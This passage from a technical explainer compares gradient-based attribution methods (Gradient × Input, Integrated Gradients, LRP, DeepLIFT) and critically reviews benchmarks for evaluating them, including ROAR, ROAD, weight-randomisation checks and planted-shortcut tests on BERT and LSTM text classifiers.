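Two other methods in the comparison, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, are closely related to Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Methods listed under different names in a benchmark may therefore be computing the same scores.

LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum. If an output neuron's value aₖ is the sum of the terms aⱼwⱼₖ from the neurons below it, with the bias treated as a neuron whose value is always 1, then neuron j's share is aⱼwⱼₖ. One layer down, neuron i receives the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of neuron j's share. The aⱼ cancels, which leaves aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ. This cancellation repeats at every layer, so an input feature receives its own value times the product of the weights along each active route to the output, summed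 over the routes. In a ReLU network that sum of products is the gradient, so the result is Gradient × Input. Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. both published this proof in 2016.

LRP is a family of rules, and the proof covers the basic one. Researchers usually add a small number ε to the denominators to avoid dividing by zero, which gives ε-LRP. Ancona and colleagues described ε-LRP for any activation function f, the nonlinear function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum z. In their description, ε-LRP is backpropagation with the ratio f(z)/z in place of the derivative f′(z), and the result is multiplied by the input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when it is negative, so ε-LRP and Gradient × Input agree apart from the effect of ε. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 for large z, the ratio and the derivative can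 differ widely. At z = 3, the derivative is about 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.33.

The ratio f(z)/z becomes very large near z = 0 if f isn't zero there. The sigmoid, which is common in older networks, equals 0.5 at zero, for example. Ancona and colleagues found that in such cases ε-LRP put nearly all the credit on a few features and gave no meaningful attributions.

The equivalence also limits an objection in the original Integrated Gradients paper, that LRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. The objection doesn't apply to LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks when biases are counted as neurons, because the rule then gives Gradient × Input, which depends only on the function. It still holds for other versions of LRP.

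Similarly, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at each nonlinear function with the function's average slope between the value of z at the reference input and its value at the actual input, then multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. (This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule; a later rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.) DeepLIFT is the same as ε-LRP when the reference input is zero, the network has no biases, and its activation functions are zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are. All four methods therefore give the same scores in a bias-free ReLU network with zero as the reference input.

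In other networks, DeepLIFT is often a good approximation to Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network, while DeepLIFT averages the slope at each neuron separately, which takes a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that the two behaved very similarly in most of their experiments, but not in networks that multiply activations together, as the gates of an LSTM do. In their example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), the output at (3, 1) is 2, but their formula for DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4. Each factor gets credit for the whole product, as with x₁·x₂.

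Ancona and colleagues also identify when all of these methods agree with occlusion. They define a property called sensitivity-n, which holds if, for every group of n features, the scores add up to the change in output from setting the whole group to zero. Completeness with a zero reference input is the case in which the group contains every feature, and occlusion satisfies the case n = 1 by definition. They prove that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion satisfy the property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five are identical, so a benchmark can't show which is best. This happened in a very shallow network that they trained to classify film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of the others and all the methods gave equivalent results.

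### Cost and convergence

Integrated Gradients requires a forward and a backward pass for every step in the sum, so the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend take 20 to 300 times as much computation as Gradient × Input. They found that this many steps approximated the integral to within 5%, although their translation system needed more because it was highly nonlinear. Hesse and colleagues found that the scores for their image networks settled after about 128 steps.

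The steps don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, and the wait may be much shorter than you would expect from these numbers. But this takes more memory, which Captum lists as growing in proportion to the number of steps. The time and memory are unlikely to matter to someone who wants to look at a few explanations, but they matter a good deal to someone who computes attributions for a whole dataset, or at every step of training to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues cite a report by Liu and Avci that using Integrated Gradients in this way made training take thirty times as long.

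Completeness lets the user check whether the number of steps is large enough by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two forward passes to compute. If they don't match, Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps. For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), their formula with m steps gives each feature a score of 3 × (1 + 1/m). The correct total is 6, but the formula gives 12 with one step, 6.3 with 20 and 6.06 with 100, because it samples the far end of each interval. Sampling the middle would give the exact answer here with a single step, so the choice of sampling points can matter as much as their number.

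The check can miss errors that cancel out. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with zero as the reference input, the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, double the correct scores, but they still add up to the correct total of zero. A more reliable test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. In this example, two steps give 1.5 and −1.5, so the approximation has not converged.

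## How are attributions tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

An Integrated Gradients score can be a poor guide to what the network relied on, even when the integral is computed accurately. The true contributions in an ordinary network are unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They delete features and observe the output, plant features whose role they already know, compare the scores with people's judgement, randomise the network's weights, or compare the scores with the measured effects of interventions. These tests often give conflicting results, and each test's ranking of attribution methods can change with details such as the colour that replaces a deleted pixel.

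### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features with a neutral value in order of their scores, highest first, and records the network's output after each step. If the attribution is good, the output should fall quickly. Suppose a model rates how negative a film review is from four words, where xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't:

F = 6·min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 2·x₃ + x₄

The first two words might be "dreadful" and "unwatchable", either of which alone adds all six points. With all four words, the output is 9. Gradient × Input gives the words scores of 0, 0, 2 and 1, because the min has saturated. Integrated Gradients, with zero as the reference input, gives 3, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the output as words are removed in each order, with tied words removed from left to right.

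| Words deleted | Integrated Gradients order | Gradient × Input order | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "area over the perturbation curve" is a common way to reduce such a curve to one number. It adds up the drop in output after each deletion and divides by the number of deletions plus one. For Integrated Gradients the drops are 0, 6, 8 and 9, which gives 23/5 = 4.6. Gradient × Input gets 3.4, slightly worse than the 3.5 for random orders. But if the test stops after one deletion, Gradient × Input scores higher, because it deletes x₃ first, which lowers the output by 2, while Integrated Gradients deletes x₁ first, which alone doesn't change the output.

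An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so the output should rise quickly. Here the output goes 0, 6, 6, 8, 9 in the Integrated Gradients order and 0, 2, 3, 9, 9 in the Gradient × Input order. Deleting the lowest-scoring features first produces the same inputs in reverse, and some papers do this instead.

A steep curve is evidence that the highest-scoring features jointly matter to the output. It gives little information about the individual scores, because the test uses only their order.

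### Masked inputs and retraining

An image with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it because it is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues note that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of losing important features. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the problem can be. When the experimenters replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet image's pixels with the mean colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

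Their alternative is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It uses the attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy on the altered test images, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues did this on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for each setting. Their controls were a random ranking of pixels and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

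Integrated Gradients used a black reference input and 25 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Dataset | Nothing removed | Random | Edge detector | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68% | 63.53% | 65.94% | 68.20% | 29.41% |
| Birdsnap | 66.65% | 38.12% | 44.33% | 60.30% | 14.93% |
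| Food-101 | 84.54% | 68.37% | 69.58% | 80.87% | 27.81% |

Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three datasets and at every level of pixel removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared attribution maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. The plain gradient also did worse than random choice in most settings. Hooker and colleagues did not test Gradient × Input.

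The worse-than-random result for Integrated Gradients depends partly on how the benchmark treated negative scores. It ranked pixels by signed score, so the last 10% to remain were those with the most negative scores, which may matter a good deal to the network. When the scores were squared first, so that only their size counted, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result.

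### Does ROAR test the model or the data?

A common objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one the attribution was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as closer to a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A correct attribution ranks that feature first, ROAR removes it, and the retrained network learns to use the other. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

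Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that features can be redundant. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed features were very probably informative to the original network too. They also argue that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features, because accuracy should drop suddenly once all of them are gone.

They also offer an artificial example in ROAR's favour, but it can also be read as supporting the ordinary deletion test, which does not retrain the model. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 first, as the worst possible attribution. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as these 12 were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features started to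 be removed. But their formula adds the same random noise, in fixed proportions, to all 16 features. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it, just as the suppressor variable x₂ cancelled the noise in x₁. If the original model did this, removing those features lowered its accuracy because it was using them. So although ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, the ordinary deletion test may well be right about which features the model uses.

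### ROAD and the shape of the mask

Another difficulty with retraining, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out, is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method correctly finds a horse, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a horse-shaped hole, from which the network can infer the label.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on only the masks, which show which pixels a method selected but not the values of those pixels. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

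Their own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels less conspicuously. It sets each one to a weighted mean of its neighbours, weighting the four adjacent pixels by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

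The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, by deleting either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. With mean-colour filling and retraining, the rankings from the two orders were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.01), but with the new filling the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also nearly agreed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cuts computation by about 99% and lets the test use the original network again.

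The choice of filling also changed which method ranked best. With mean-colour filling, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four versions when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, and the best when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. With ROAD's filling, it was best in both orders, and plain Integrated Gradients was second, ahead of the squared version that had done so well in Hooker and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks and images, so this doesn't refute the earlier ranking, but it is a reason not to assume the ranking holds elsewhere.

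ROAD doesn't remove every artefact. Song, Cha and Seo (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023; presented at a workshop in 2026) blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses no information about the network, so by a standard theorem of information theory it can't make a map more informative about the network, and it shouldn't improve the results. But in 81 comparisons on three image datasets, including both Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with squared scores, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result 76 times and the ROAD result 78 times, though many of the individual differences were small.

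The likely reason is that blurry maps remove solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed a random 50% of the pixels and retrained, which gave 70.99% accuracy. Removing a single random rectangle of the same area gave 28.15%. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The best methods had smooth maps, and smoothing another method's map made it perform as well as they did.

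Some of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead in the original ROAR experiments may therefore come from the shape of its masks, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects. But shape probably doesn't fully explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random pixel selection, because the randomly selected pixels were scattered too.

### Planted features and human agreement

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter builds a dataset in which a network can succeed only by using a known part of the input. The experimenter then trains a network on it, confirms that the network is accurate, and checks whether the high attribution scores fall on that part.

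In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included the espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant to the label. They found that the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso. They did not test Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients.

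If a method highlights the baboon here and the network is accurate, the method has probably failed. That inference is weaker for this network because its accuracy was about 77%, so it may sometimes have used the wrong photograph. Success on such tests is also hard to generalise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) mentions an attempt to create images with known correct maps. The attempt worked only for very simple models, and the results weren't a reliable guide to what happened with more complex ones.

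Human agreement is easier to measure on natural data. People outline the object in a photograph or mark the words that justify a label, and the experimenter calculates how much of the attribution falls within the marked areas. This can show whether users are likely to find an explanation sensible, but not whether it is faithful, because the network may have used something that people would ignore. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful attribution for that classifier would highlight the snow and score poorly against an outline of the animal.

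### Comparison with causal interventions

An experimenter can also change one thing in the network or its input, measure the change in output, and compare it with the attribution score. Inside a network, the usual method is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value on another input. For inputs, Tomsett and colleagues describe a 2018 metric that deletes one feature at a time and correlates the scores with the resulting drops in output.

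In the film-review example, deleting each word separately lowers the output by 0, 0, 2 and 1. These drops equal the Gradient × Input scores, so their correlation is 1. The Integrated Gradients scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1 have a correlation of −0.64 with the same drops. Integrated Gradients did better on the deletion curve, with the same model and scores, though neither test contains an error. The results differ because "dreadful" and "unwatchable" are redundant, so deleting only one of them has no effect, but the deletion curve eventually removes both.

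An intervention gives direct evidence of how one change affects the original network. It doesn't determine how to divide credit among interacting features, and an unnatural replacement value is as much of a problem here as in a deletion test.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran a much-cited test of a weaker requirement. If an attribution explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the new heatmap with the original after each stage. The networks included Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

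Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was randomised. The plain gradient changed, as it should. The results for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was randomised.

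The outline survives because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from the reference input. For example, if three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 5, −2 and 1, Gradient × Input gives 0, −0.2 and 1. If randomisation changes the gradients to −3, 4 and −2, the scores become 0, 0.4 and −2. The nonzero scores change sign, but the black pixel still gets zero, the dim one a small score and the bright one a large score. A heatmap of absolute values would therefore still look like the picture. Adebayo and colleagues found the same for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, and warned that an analyst could mistake the resulting maps of digits for legitimate explanations.

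Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of task confounds the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so good maps of a trained network and a random one might both highlight the digit. On their own tasks, where the image showed the relevant object among others or only part of an object, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test it had failed on ordinary images. They still accept that an attribution should depend on the model, but conclude that a carefully run test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

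Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the top-down randomisation test to rank methods. They prove that the usual measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that outputs random numbers gets an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which would help gradient methods to pass. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the layers above can't either. A faithful map should then give the lake a score near zero before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is a sign of faithfulness.

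The same paper reports a conflict between tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomisation, but they clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered regions of the image with a blurred copy. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so independent confirmation would be useful, though this doesn't affect the proof about noise.

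The weight-randomisation test is still useful for finding maps that barely depend on the network, but passing it is weak evidence of quality. For Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, the test gives a practical reason to display the signs of attributions, since a heatmap without them can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

### Do the metrics agree with one another?

Tomsett and colleagues used a method from psychological testing to check the metrics themselves. A valid metric must be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, so an unreliable metric can be ruled out without knowing the true attributions. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also stresses in applying similar checks.

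Researchers trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, two other attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour, Gradient × Input came first. When they used random colours instead, a version of SHAP came first. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, Gradient × Input came last with either replacement, and the edge detector was among the best.

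Part of the reversal again came from negative scores. "Lowest first" meant most negative first, but negative scores seemed to mean little on images where the network was very confident, and its confidence was above 0.99 on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did better than random. The edge detector probably benefited because it gives low scores to flat areas of colour, which the network can lose without much harm.

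The metrics also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48 with the edge detector included and 0.37 without it, because the edge detector's rank was consistent across images. Different metrics also barely agreed about individual maps. For Gradient × Input, the correlation across images between the single-deletion metric and the deletion curve was 0.11.

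The average scores were nevertheless precise, because 10,000 images is a large sample. A benchmark can therefore identify the method with the best average score but still give little help to someone who needs to trust the explanation of a single image. Tomsett and colleagues note that testing one network can show only that metrics *can* be unreliable. They did not test Integrated Gradients, and their Gradient × Input results may not apply to it because, although their network had no bias terms, its normalisation layers subtract constants that can act like biases. Later comparisons of image attributions by Gevaert and colleagues and in the LATEC benchmark also found that metrics disagree.

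### What a benchmark must state

A ranking of attribution methods means little without a description of the model, including its architecture, its training data and the output that the attribution explains. For example, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients must tie in a bias-free ReLU network if the output is a logit and the reference input is zero.

Benchmark results should be reported with the metric's settings as well as its name. In the experiments above, the winning method changed with the order of deletion, the replacement value, and whether scores were signed or absolute. In the film-review example, it changed with the stopping point.

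Researchers have to state both the reference input and the replacement value, because the two may differ. Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients from a black image but replaced deleted pixels with the mean colour. A black pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though replacing it with the mean colour changes the image and may change the prediction.

For text, the benchmark must also state how it combines the scores for a token's embedding dimensions into one score, because this choice can change which token ranks higher. Suppose one token has scores of 3 and −3, and another has 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 0 and 2, which ranks the second token higher. Taking the length of each score vector gives about 4.2 and 1.4, which ranks the first token higher.

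Finally, a benchmark needs a random control, and the control's masks should have roughly the same shape as those of the methods under test. In the bird experiment by Song and colleagues, a retrained network reached 61.95% accuracy when 90% of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but 5.33% when the same share was removed as one rectangle. A method whose masks left the network with 30% accuracy would look excellent against the first control and poor against the second.

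## How do the two methods perform on text classifiers?

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can both find the words that a text classifier relies on. How well they do so depends heavily on the model and on how the user combines the scores for the dimensions of a token's embedding into one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) opens with a BERT model that classifies a sentence from a film review containing the word "eastwood". The plain gradient gives this word the highest score in the sentence, Gradient × Input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model judges films by the names in them couldn't tell from these scores whether it does.

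### Three datasets and five properties

Much of the case for gradient methods on text comes from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on three datasets in which people had marked the words that justified each label. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other two, it judges the sentiment of film reviews, which average 835 tokens, and tweets, which average about 20.

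The methods were Gradient × Input, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion, LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values, but not Integrated Gradients. Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties:

- Human agreement with the marked words.
- Confidence indication, which is how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness, measured with a deletion test that masks 10% more of the tokens at each step.
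- Rationale consistency, which is whether two models get similar scores for a text when their internal activations on it are similar.
- Dataset consistency, the same comparison for two texts and one model.

They scaled each measure to lie between 0 and 1 and took the average. These are the averages for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
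| Gradient × Input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

With the L2 norm, which is the length of the vector of scores, Gradient × Input is the best method on tweets and close to the best on the other two datasets. With a mean, it is worse than random scores on film reviews and not much better than them elsewhere. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, Gradient × Input with an L2 norm came first four times, the plain gradient and LIME twice each, and Guided Backpropagation once. LIME came first for BERT on e-SNLI and for the convolutional network on tweets. The conclusion that gradient methods do best on text therefore applies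 only to gradient methods with an L2 norm. Multiplying by the input matters much less than the choice of aggregation, since the plain gradient with the same norm is within 0.06 of Gradient × Input in every column.

The averages also don't show how weak the results were on long texts. In the deletion test, a lower area under the performance curve is better. For BERT, Gradient × Input with an L2 norm scored about 37 on e-SNLI and on tweets, compared with 56 for a random ranking. On film reviews it scored 50.2 versus 49.3 for the random ranking, and even the best method scored 49.1. This test therefore provides no good evidence that any of the methods found the words BERT was using in a long review, although the test set had only 199 reviews.

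Gradient × Input has a clearer advantage in computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, sampled Shapley values required about 330 times as many operations as Gradient × Input, and LIME required about four times as many. On film reviews, however, LIME required about 750 times as many operations as Gradient × Input.

### What a mean cancels and a norm discards

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging hundreds of values smooths out their differences. The values also have different signs, so they cancel. Suppose a model outputs a logit for "negative review" and uses three-number embeddings. The embedding of "dull" is (2, 1, −1) and the gradient there is (3, −4, 1), so the products are 6, −4 and −1. The table compares "dull" with two other tokens.

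| Token | Products | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 6, −4, −1 | 0.33 | 7.28 |
| the | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| charming | −6, 4, 1 | −0.33 | 7.28 |

The mean ranks "the" above "dull". The L2 norm puts "dull" well ahead, but it gives "charming" exactly the same score, although one word raises the logit and the other lowers it. A norm is never negative, so it can't show which label a word supports.

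In theory, the signed sum is the better choice for Gradient × Input because it is the first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the whole embedding vector became zero. The mean gives the same token ranking, since it is this sum divided by the number of dimensions. For "dull", the estimate is 1 because the changes in the three dimensions would mostly offset one another.

The L2 norm of the products doesn't estimate the effect of removing the token, and it also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. For example, if the embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1 and their norm is 1.41. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same two vectors become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), so both products and their norm are zero. Rotating every embedding in a model and adding a layer that undoes the rotation would therefore change the L2 scores without changing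 any prediction. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients thus lose implementation invariance when the user combines their scores with an L2 norm, and Integrated Gradients also loses completeness. Rotation doesn't affect the L2 norm of the plain gradient, because it doesn't change a vector's length.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tested whether attributions find words that a model is known to use. They took two sets of film reviews (SST2, with about 20 tokens per text, and IMDB, with texts about ten times longer) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Into some of the texts they inserted invented tokens that determined the label, in one of three ways:

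- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

To make each example, they picked a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't treat every text with an invented token as special.

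Two checks showed that the models used the shortcuts. On a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Learning the shortcut lowered ordinary performance by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

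Precision is the share of shortcut tokens ranked first when the shortcut is a single token, or in the top two for the other shortcuts. The table shows the average over the three datasets. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients use the signed sum. "Mask" stands for BERT's mask token or, for the LSTM, its token for unknown words.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
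|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, zero reference | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, mask reference | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, probability, zero reference | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
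| Integrated Gradients, probability, mask reference | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The four rows for Integrated Gradients use 1,000 steps. Bastings and colleagues also ran each with 100 steps. Only the figure for BERT with probabilities and a mask reference changed by more than 0.01, falling from 0.41 to 0.33.

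Mean rank is how far down the list a developer must read, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. These are the mean ranks for IMDB, which has the longest texts:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 50 |
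| Gradient × Input | 106 | 214 | 189 | 1 | 212 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, zero reference | 105 | 213 | 190 | 1 | 118 | 95 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, mask reference | 1 | 109 | 83 | 1 | 113 | 89 |
| Integrated Gradients, probability, zero reference | 105 | 213 | 190 | 3 | 118 | 95 |
| Integrated Gradients, probability, mask reference | 10 | 106 | 95 | 1 | 117 | 111 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 2 | 97 | 56 | 1 | 82 | 40 |

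On BERT, the plain gradient with an L2 norm was almost perfect and far better than any version of Integrated Gradients, although some researchers had judged it "too simplistic" or rejected it because its scores have no sign. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token of each pair, and Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did better. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip past layers, make its gradients less noisy.

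Each experiment was run only once, so small differences in the tables mean little. The shortcuts are also unusual because one or two tokens determine the label, whereas real classifiers often combine many weak cues. But a method that misses the only evidence in a text is unlikely to identify weaker evidence reliably.

### Why the signed sum fails on BERT

With the single-token shortcut on IMDB, Gradient × Input gave the token an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. It ranked the token first in 59% of texts, yet the mean rank was 106, so the average rank in the other 41% must have been about 257. The texts are roughly 200 words long, and BERT splits some words into several tokens, so a rank of 257 is near the very bottom of the list, where extreme scores with the wrong sign fall.

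One likely cause is that BERT normalises each token's vector immediately after the embedding layer. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling or halving the vector does not change the output. The signed sum measures how the output responds to scaling a vector, so if the scores are for the vectors before normalisation, the sum should be zero for every token. Whatever remains is mostly rounding error, which is largest where the gradient is largest and can have either sign.

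This would also explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero reference has the same precision as Gradient × Input on BERT, whether it explains logits or probabilities. If scaling the input doesn't change the output, the gradient at a fraction α of the way from zero to the input is the gradient at the input divided by α. The sum over m steps is then Gradient × Input multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The output changes only at zero, which isn't one of the steps. Bastings and colleagues don't propose this explanation, but a user could test for the problem with a completeness check, because the scores would add up to about zero however much the output at the input differed from the output at zero.

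### Why the two studies recommend different configurations

Atanasova and colleagues found Gradient × Input with an L2 norm to be the strongest configuration, while Bastings and colleagues recommend the plain gradient with an L2 norm for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. Their conclusions differ mostly because they tested different things. Bastings and colleagues tried Gradient × Input only as a signed sum, so their results don't contradict the finding about Gradient × Input with an L2 norm. The signed sum ranks tokens exactly as the mean does, and both studies found that this ranking works badly on BERT.

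The results for the plain gradient seem contradictory. Its mean does well in the table from Atanasova and colleagues, but its precision on BERT was only 0.34 to 0.46 in the shortcut tests. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) probably explains this. Its plain-gradient function returns absolute values, so positive and negative values can't cancel, and the "mean" is in effect another norm. If Atanasova and colleagues used a similar function, the results don't conflict.

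The results for LSTMs are harder to reconcile. Gradient × Input with a mean averaged only 0.43 to 0.48 on the five properties, although the equivalent signed sum found planted tokens well. The planted tokens push strongly towards one label, which suits a signed score. The five properties include agreement with people and consistency between models. This difference between the tests may explain the gap, but neither study shows that it does.

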